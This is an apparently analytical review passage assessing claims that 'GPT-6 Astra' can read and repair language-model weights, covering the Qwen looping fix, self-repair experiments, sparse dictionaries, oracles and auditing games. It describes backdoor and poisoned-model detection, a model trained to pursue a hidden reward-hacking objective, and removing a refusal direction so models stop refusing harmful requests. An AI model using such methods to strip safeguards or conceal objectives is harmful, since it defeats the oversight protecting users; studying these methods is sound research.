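Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), an article on a technology news site, concludes that Astra's real contribution was finding the fault. This may overstate what Astra found, since the prompt and Qwen's documentation had both mentioned looping. Astra still had to hypothesize that a single direction caused the loops, and work out how to find that direction and where to remove it.

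Wang and colleagues identify the recipe as a case of activation steering, a known technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its vectors while it runs. Ordinary steering often adds a fixed amount, whereas Astra's edit is stored in the weights and adds *v* · *h* times *u*, an amount that depends on what the model is processing. Astra got the loop direction from activations, by running texts through the model, and used the weights mainly to decide which columns to change. The Qwen repair is therefore only weak evidence that Astra can read a model from its weights, though it is good evidence that Astra can investigate a running one.

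Wang and colleagues do credit one of Astra's choices, the use of short invented texts, which they found gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real answers did. In Barry's test the difference was only about four points, perhaps because he used a linear program to choose the columns more carefully, which made up for a poorer direction.

### Taking the loops away

If the edit works by stopping loops, it shouldn't help a model that doesn't loop. Takehi and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 270M, which loops rarely. Astra had the same tools and 50 requests, and raised the MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Only 8.5% of the unedited model's answers reached the limit. If those answers had finished and been as accurate as the rest, the score would have been

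6.8% / (1 − 0.085) ≈ 7.4%

so there was little for Astra to gain by removing loops. But Gemma is also a third of Qwen's size and worse at mathematics, and its score could have stayed low for those reasons.

A better comparison uses the same model without the loops. Novaknown reports that a GitHub user, carlostoledo1891, posted such a test in the MIT team's repository on 3 November. The user repeated the original measurement and got nearly the same result, a score of 7.2% with 93.1% of answers reaching the token limit. The user then turned thinking mode off, which is Qwen's default for this model. With that setting, the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts the answers. Only 6 of 2,000 answers ran out of tokens, compared with about 1,860 before.

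This makes the sixfold improvement much less impressive, since anyone could have had a similar score by turning thinking off. The MIT team replied that they had tested "a reasonable setting where the model loops", and that turning thinking off doesn't fix the weights. Both points are fair, but Qwen recommends a different setting for thinking mode, with more randomness in the choice of words and, for competition mathematics, a limit of 81,920 tokens. The comparison also depends on the token limit, since the unedited model without thinking scores only 30.0% with 8,000 tokens.

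The same result supports the diagnosis, because it confirms that Qwen could already solve about half of these problems and that looping was hiding this ability. The MIT numbers are consistent with this. After the edit, the share of answers that finished within the limit rose by about 60 points and the score rose by 40, so roughly two in three of the newly finished answers were correct. Takehi and colleagues say that fixing loops is not the same as making a model better at mathematics.

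Jonathan Coletti completed the comparison by running the edited model both ways. These are his MATH-500 scores, as Novaknown reports them:

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited by Astra | 50.2% | 43.6% |

The edit raises the score by 43 points where the model loops and lowers it by about two where it doesn't (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3). It also slightly lowers scores on grade-school word problems and on IFEval with thinking off. This is the most convincing support for Astra's account of the symptom, because the edit changed little besides the loops. The small loss suggests that the loop direction is also useful in ordinary text.

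None of these controls tests whether the loops come from layers 15 and 19. Turning thinking off restores the score without changing any weights, and in Kundu's replication, Claude achieved a similar gain by changing the output end of the model. These remedies and the edit to layers 15 and 19 are too different to all be corrections of the same faulty part. The location could be tested by making the same edit with α = 1 in other pairs of layers. If those edits stopped the loops equally well, there would be no particular reason to think layers 15 and 19 are the source.

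### Repairs by a fixed procedure

Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, takes Barry's point further and removes the language model from the whole process. The method is a fixed procedure that only ever runs the network forwards:

1. It compares the largest value in each weight matrix with the typical value, and the longest row with the typical row, to find damaged matrices.
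2. It runs the network on examples of good and bad behaviour and looks for the layer where their activations differ most, relative to how much they vary within each group.
3. It chooses an edit from a short list. The choices include cutting extreme values down to size, correcting a shift in a layer's averages, and removing a direction with the same formula that Astra used.
4. It tests the edited network on separate examples, and restores the old weights if the gain is too small or other abilities suffer.

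Using fixed thresholds to choose which edit to try succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% when a language model with 27 billion weights chose from the same list. Those percentages match 5 out of 6 and 2 out of 6, so there may have been few cases. The language model was also much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Even so, some of these repairs can evidently be made without any understanding of the network, so a successful repair of that kind is poor evidence of understanding.

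One of Yao's edits addresses overlong reasoning without looking for its source. It changes the output weights for the marker that ends a model's thinking, so that the marker becomes more likely when the vector resembles those from repetitive stretches of text. Calculating the change took only eight practice answers. On an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the best edited model solved 84.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Only three of five sets of practice answers produced an edit that passed the final check, and those three averaged 75.4%.

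Yao's procedure depends on a person to make part of the diagnosis first. Someone has to notice that the model loops, supply examples with and without the fault, and put a suitable edit on the list. Astra wrote its own examples and chose its own method.

Yao also proves a limit on such repairs. If an edit changes one layer and leaves the earlier ones alone, that layer can only recombine the values it already receives. If the earlier layers give identical values for two problems with different answers, no change to the later layer can make the network answer both correctly. This fits what happened with Qwen and Gemma, where an edit could unlock an ability the network already had but couldn't add a missing one. The proof doesn't rule out repairs in which Astra rewrites several layers together.

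### A model that repairs a copy of itself

Astra's diagnosis of Qwen is hard to check because nobody knows for certain what causes the loops. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, avoided this problem by creating the fault themselves. They copied Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and overwrote eight neighbouring rows of one MLP's output matrix in the copy with random noise. The noise was 200 times as large as the matrix's normal values, and the damaged copy could solve almost nothing.

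The team then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it that some values had been corrupted, as might happen in a memory fault, but not which or how many. The model could read the copy's weights in Python, run the copy up to 20 times and compare the copy's answers before and after an edit, but it could not train the copy or read its own healthy weights. It found the corrupted matrix and wrote new values into the damaged rows. The copy's accuracy on 200 unseen mathematics problems rose from 0% to 33%. The repair was partial, since the healthy model scores about 57% on other problems from the same collection.

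GPT-6 Astra tested its repair only on written mathematics problems, but the repaired copy also recovered 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy on six sets of questions about images. On one set, which asks a model to click the right place on a screen, the score rose from 0% to 89%, compared with 93% for the undamaged model. A patch that suited only the mathematics problems would not have improved these scores. The improvement is what one would expect if Astra had found the actual fault, and the researchers knew that it had.

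However, finding this fault didn't require knowing what the matrix does. A row filled with noise of that size is about 200 times as long as a normal one, and the first step of Yao's procedure, which doesn't run the network, should detect it. A script that found the eight rows and set them to zero would be the natural baseline. Still, smaller models in the same family failed with the same tools. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion-weight models ran a dozen or more tests and submitted their edits even though the edited copies had scored 0%.

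Fan and colleagues also had the 27B model edit its own weights to improve its mathematics, with more guidance than Astra had. Each session began with a report of how the model fails, including how many answers end in repetition, and the tools included a ready-made function for weakening a direction in a matrix. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit. The best of the remaining edits raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Before the model could submit an edit in these sessions, the team tested the edit on problems the model couldn't use in its search. This guards against keeping an edit that scored well by chance, but as with Astra's repair of Qwen, a higher score doesn't establish that the model was right about the cause of its failures.

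A planted fault could test the diagnosis itself if it stood out less. For example, shuffling the columns of one MLP's output matrix would only reorder the values within each row, so a search for unusual numbers would find nothing. Each hidden unit would respond to the same things as before but add the wrong pattern to the vector. To put the columns back in order, a reader would have to work out what each unit detects and what it should write.

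## Comparison with interpretability work led by people

Most mechanistic interpretability relies on activations, because they show which of a network's many possible computations it actually performs on a given input.

### How researchers explain a component

Replacing activations tests whether a component causes a behaviour. The researcher starts with two texts that call for different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". They run the model on both and save the activations from the Eiffel Tower text. Then they run the Colosseum text again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the city. Let *D* be the model's score for Paris minus its score for Rome:

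share restored = (*D* after replacement − *D* for Colosseum) / (*D* for Eiffel Tower − *D* for Colosseum)

If *D* is 4 for the Eiffel Tower text, −4 for the Colosseum text and 2 after the replacement, the share is 6/8, or 75%. The researcher calculates this share for each component.

These numbers need a baseline, since a replacement can change the answer just by disrupting the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow topic. They replaced only the part of the fine-tuned model's vector along one direction with the same part from the original model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Their baseline direction was the difference between the model's own vectors at two random places in ordinary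 conversations. They rejected purely random directions because a model may use one so little that replacing the part along it has almost no effect.

Sparse dictionaries are for units that do several things at once. In the earlier example of hidden units that compute *b* + *p* and *b* − *p*, the activations of 11 and 3 combine the ball's column, 7, with the paddle's, 4:

(11, 3) = 7 × (1, 1) + 4 × (1, −1)

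so the direction (1, 1) carries the ball's column and (1, −1) carries the paddle's. To look for such directions in a language model, researchers record a layer's vector *h* at each token of a large body of text. They then train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector from a few directions:

*f* = max(0, *Eh* + *c*)

rebuilt *h* = *Gf* + *d*

The columns of *G* are the directions, called features, and *f* holds their strengths. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt vector and penalizes the total size of *f*, which keeps most strengths at zero. The method works best if each feature is absent from most texts, so it might fail on the paddle network, where both positions always matter.

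Someone then has to label each feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest. They can check a label by predicting where else the feature will appear, or by strengthening the feature and seeing what the model does. Goworek and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet as an example of work with a dictionary of millions of features. At one minute per feature, a person working full-time would take about eight years to label a million features.

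An attribution graph connects features to explain one particular answer. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Researchers replace the model's MLPs with sparse features that imitate them and hold the attention patterns fixed. They then calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer, discard weak connections and group similar features by hand. The resulting graph leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To check it, they replace the Texas features with California ones in the original model, which then answers "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published this example in 2025 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

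A graph explains the model's behavior on a single prompt, while the matrix products that Astra used to find copying heads apply to every prompt. However, those products also include connections that the model never uses.

Finding a direction by comparing contrasting texts takes much less work, and Astra found Qwen's loop direction this way. Arditi and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the average vectors for the two sets. Removing the resulting direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Kundu notes that Astra's repair closely resembles this work. The method can only find a difference that the researcher thought to look for.

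### Access, labour and cost

Astra does not use activations in its unaided or code-assisted readings, so they differ in kind from all of these methods. The table's running times for unaided reading come from *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), in which Astra explained networks trained on simulated medical records.

| Method | Access needed | Largest network in these examples | Human labour | Computing cost | Form of the explanation | How researchers verify it |
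|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | Activations, and the ability to change them | At least 1.7 billion weights | Choosing texts and components | One run per component | Each component's effect on an answer | Comparison with a baseline replacement |
| Sparse dictionary | Activations on a large body of text | Claude 3 Sonnet (size undisclosed) | Labelling up to millions of features | High, because it trains a second network | List of labelled directions | Predicting where a feature appears, or changing its strength |
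| Attribution graph | Weights, activations and sparse features | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) | A few hours per prompt | High to train the features, then low per prompt | Diagram of one answer | Changing features in the original model |
| Contrasting texts | Activations on two sets of texts | 72 billion weights | Writing or choosing the texts | One run per text | One direction | Removing or adding the direction |
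| Astra, unaided | Printed weights and a description of the inputs | 23,824 weights to name a task, 190 million to pick out a poisoned model | Writing the prompt and checking the answer | 23 to 62 minutes per reply on networks of up to 3,457 weights | Description or verdict | Comparison with the known task |
| Astra, code-assisted | Weights in Python | 7.2 million weights to list copying heads; failed at 270 million | Writing the prompt and checking the answer | 4 minutes and 9,000 tokens for the Breakout network | List of heads, or a program | Comparison with measured heads or the network's moves |

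The rows for Astra show little human labour partly because researchers already knew the answers. On an unfamiliar network, someone would still have to check Astra's readings, probably by running the network. The readings themselves cost little. Kundu's 193 runs with Claude cost $83.38, about 43 cents each.

Small differences in access can matter as much as the choice of method. Astra never picked out the sycophantic Gemma model from weights alone, but in Kundu's version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all six attempts, two on each of three pairs of models. Kundu gave Claude the model's vocabulary and embedding, which can be used to translate directions in the weights into words. He had also trained the models himself. With these differences, the result doesn't show that Claude reads weights better than Astra.

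### What weights add when Astra can run the network

Each of Liu and Yang's networks predicts whether a patient will die within a month of a brain haemorrhage. Liu and Yang planted an artificial relationship in the simulated records, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. They invented the laboratory values so that medical knowledge couldn't help Astra. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. A run counted as a success if the formula contained the planted relationship with at least half its strength in the network.

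| Weights in the network | Unaided | Python, with weights and predictions | Python, with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Astra's failures without tools had a simple cause. It wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned, so it worked out how the network behaves near one average patient and extended that in a straight line. For two laboratory values, Liu and Yang measured the strength of an interaction as

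*F*(8, 8) − *F*(8, 2) − *F*(2, 8) + *F*(2, 2)

where *F*(8, 2) is the predicted risk, on a logarithmic scale, when one value is 8 and the other is 2. The relationship they planted gives about 1.6. Any straight-line formula gives exactly zero, so Astra's shortcut was bound to miss it.

On smaller networks, Astra did seem to follow the actual computation. Liu and Yang took two networks of 105 weights, reordered the hidden units and reversed the signs of the weights connected to half of them, which left every prediction unchanged. Astra found the same relationships at almost the same strengths, which went from 2.35 before the change to 2.44 after it in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other. A reader that relied on where particular numbers appear in the printout would have had trouble with the altered networks.

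Once Astra could run a network, seeing its weights made no measurable difference. Liu and Yang conclude that the useful skill is automated experimentation. Their results don't measure code-assisted reading as the MIT team tested it, because both versions with Python let Astra ask for the network's predictions. The networks were also easy to explore without seeing the weights, because they had at most 20 inputs and their outputs changed smoothly. Running such a network on a few thousand invented patients would reveal most of what it does. A test of a language model with as many sentences would probably miss a backdoor that responds to a single phrase.

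A script also did well in another task, for which Liu and Yang trained a network on records with some deaths among women farmers over 65 hidden. With Python, Astra found exactly this group in all six runs. A script that tried every combination of a few conditions took less than a second and identified the group as women farmers over 70. But Liu and Yang had designed the script knowing what sort of group to look for, whereas Astra planned its own search.

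### Systems trained to read networks

Researchers were automating interpretability well before Astra. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe individual neurons, based on short texts and each neuron's activations on them. To score a description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. This automates the labelling, but people still choose the method and someone has to run the network.

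Atkinson asked in 2024 why researchers don't simply train a model to turn weights into interpretations. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt of Oxford tried this in *Weight Oracles*, using a language model with 3 billion weights to interpret transformers with only about 2,000. They gave the language model the weights as vectors rather than text. A trained layer converted each row of weights into a vector, which took the place of a word in the input.

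The researchers first trained the model to calculate the output of a whole MLP in one step, but its accuracy plateaued at 45%. A classifier that ignored the MLP's weights scored 45.1%, so the model had apparently learned not to use them. They then had the model perform one matrix multiplication at a time and used ordinary code for the steps in between. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%.

To detect backdoors, the researchers trained the model on about 4,400 networks, some with harmless defects but none with a backdoor. On the standard kind of backdoor, it ranked a poisoned network above a clean one 93% of the time, but a setting that caught 94% of the poisoned networks also flagged 20% of the clean ones. Training the model first to calculate networks' outputs made detection worse on a mixture of attacks, lowering the share of pairs ranked correctly from 81% to 73%.

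Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. They record a vector *v* from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own vector *h* at a placeholder in the question, scaled to the same length:

new *h* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

In one test, a model had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Researchers asked the oracle something like "What is the secret word?", and it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The oracle matched or beat all other methods, including clever prompting, on three of four tasks. Training it took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours for a model with 70 billion.

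An oracle's answer can also be correct without reflecting how the model works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. This is less likely in the secret-word test because the word never appears in the text.

If a trained specialist such as a Weight Oracle detects a backdoor, the weights must contain some sign of it, but a general model such as Astra might still be unable to find that sign. Ahmed therefore argues that the success of trained systems doesn't show that weight reading is a native ability of language models. Astra's success would show that a model can find the sign without being shown thousands of example networks, but its failure wouldn't rule out a sign that a specialist could learn to detect. The two also tend to make different mistakes. A specialist can learn quirks of its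 training networks, while a general model can fall back on a well-known answer, as Claude did when it reported frogs in a network trained on satellite pictures.

Outsiders know of no training in interpretability that Astra received, but it may have had some. Goworek and colleagues suspect, without direct evidence, that AI companies now train their models on tasks resembling interpretability research.

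### An agent that compares activations

Minder and colleagues combined a general model with a human-designed method. They ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' vectors at each of the first five tokens. They made these differences readable by listing the words that each one most resembles, and by adding a difference to the fine-tuned model's vectors while it wrote. Adding the difference exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return.

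An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It could also ask both models a few questions. Minder and colleagues compared it with agents that could only see and request ordinary answers, using 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Another language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent received | Questions allowed | Found the broad objective (grade 2 or higher) | Found specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
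|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gain is large in the part of auditing where Astra did worst. In the Turing tests, Astra often identified the malicious adapter but never described what the adapter did. Those adapters also came from narrow training, so activation differences might well have revealed the lying or the scam.

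Narrow training makes the task unusually easy. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning texts with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average grade was above 2. Ordinary chat training also left little or no readable trace. The standard for a grade of 2 was also lenient, since naming the topic was often enough.

### Anthropic's auditing game

People have done a harder version of this task in auditing games, which Karvonen and colleagues describe as tests of whether investigators can uncover something a model has learned but doesn't reveal when asked. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the first such game, in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained.

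Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their techniques included sparse dictionaries, prompts designed to expose bad behaviour, and searches of that data. The fourth team failed, and it could only send prompts to the model. If access had made no difference, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail was the restricted one. It is also unclear which kind of access mattered, because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the data.

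The successful teams used the weights to run the model, record activations and apply their usual tools, but nobody expected them to read the numbers themselves. They also had to answer an open question about one model, whereas Astra had to choose between two models, knowing that one was bad. The game therefore sets a higher standard than any audit Astra has passed from weights alone. AI may still be able to meet it, since Minder and colleagues cite later work in which agents also uncovered a language model's planted goal.

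### The dispute over human ability

Takehi and colleagues claim that language models read and write weights "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". They base this on the game tests, the networks that Astra wrote and the Qwen repair. They believe Astra did all this by reasoning about what each part of a network computes or should compute. Few people would attempt some of these tasks by hand, but the claim rests on what one would expect of people, since the MIT team didn't measure what people can do.

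Goedecke thinks a smart machine learning researcher could perform all of the tasks. For the games, he cites his heatmaps as evidence. For Qwen, he says he would have compared looping and non-looping texts, as Astra did, and trimmed the weights that contributed most to the difference. This is basically how Heretic, a tool that stops models from refusing requests, already works.

In a post that Goworek and colleagues cite, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework for analysing attention heads, called the MIT work cool but "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky".

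Goedecke usefully distinguishes superhuman mental arithmetic, which he grants Astra, from superhuman AI research. The MIT claim conflates the two. Without tools, Astra surely beats people, who would need almost five hours just to read 17,253 weights aloud at one number per second. When both have Python, most of that advantage disappears, and success depends on knowing which calculation to do. The evidence on that point supports Goedecke, because Astra's best results came from methods that people had already published.

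Goedecke's claim is also untested. He wrote his plan for Qwen after the MIT team had published Astra's, and the right method is easier to think of once somebody has shown that it works. Without that example, a competent researcher might have tried several other ideas first, or given up. The claim that a researcher "could do it" also doesn't cover how long the work would take. Astra translated the Breakout network into a correct program in about four minutes, and nobody has reported how long a person would need.

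Astra's speed may matter more than the originality of its ideas. Goworek and colleagues argue that agents don't need to be superhuman to be useful, because interpretability tools already produce more than anyone can read. They mention J-Lens, a 2026 method from Anthropic that produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model writes. An agent as skilled as an average researcher could be valuable if it reliably inspected all of that output.

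### A fair trial

Neither the MIT team nor the critics and replicators discussed above report giving people and Astra the same networks. Goworek and colleagues come closest, printing heatmaps of their three new games and inviting readers to guess the rules before reading on, but they report no readers' answers. Their view that Astra reaches much the same conclusions as a person with a heatmap is therefore an informed opinion.

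A fair trial would give experienced interpretability researchers and Astra the same new networks and instructions under three conditions: printed weights only, Python without running the network, and Python with a limited number of runs. The researchers would not use language models. They would need much longer than Astra to analyse the printed weights, so the organisers should record how accuracy changes over time instead of setting a single deadline.

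The questions should be about what each network will do in particular situations, not the name of a game. The paddle that runs away from the ball and an image classifier with renumbered outputs would be good cases. Some of the networks should be untrained, and a simple script should take the same test.

The trial would also need many networks. Suppose Astra explains 90% of them correctly and people explain 60%. The 95% margin of error on that 30-point gap would be about 25 points with 20 networks and about 18 with 40. If Astra's lead disappeared once both sides had Python, Goedecke would be right that its advantage is arithmetic. If the lead remained, that would be the first direct evidence for the MIT claim about human ability.
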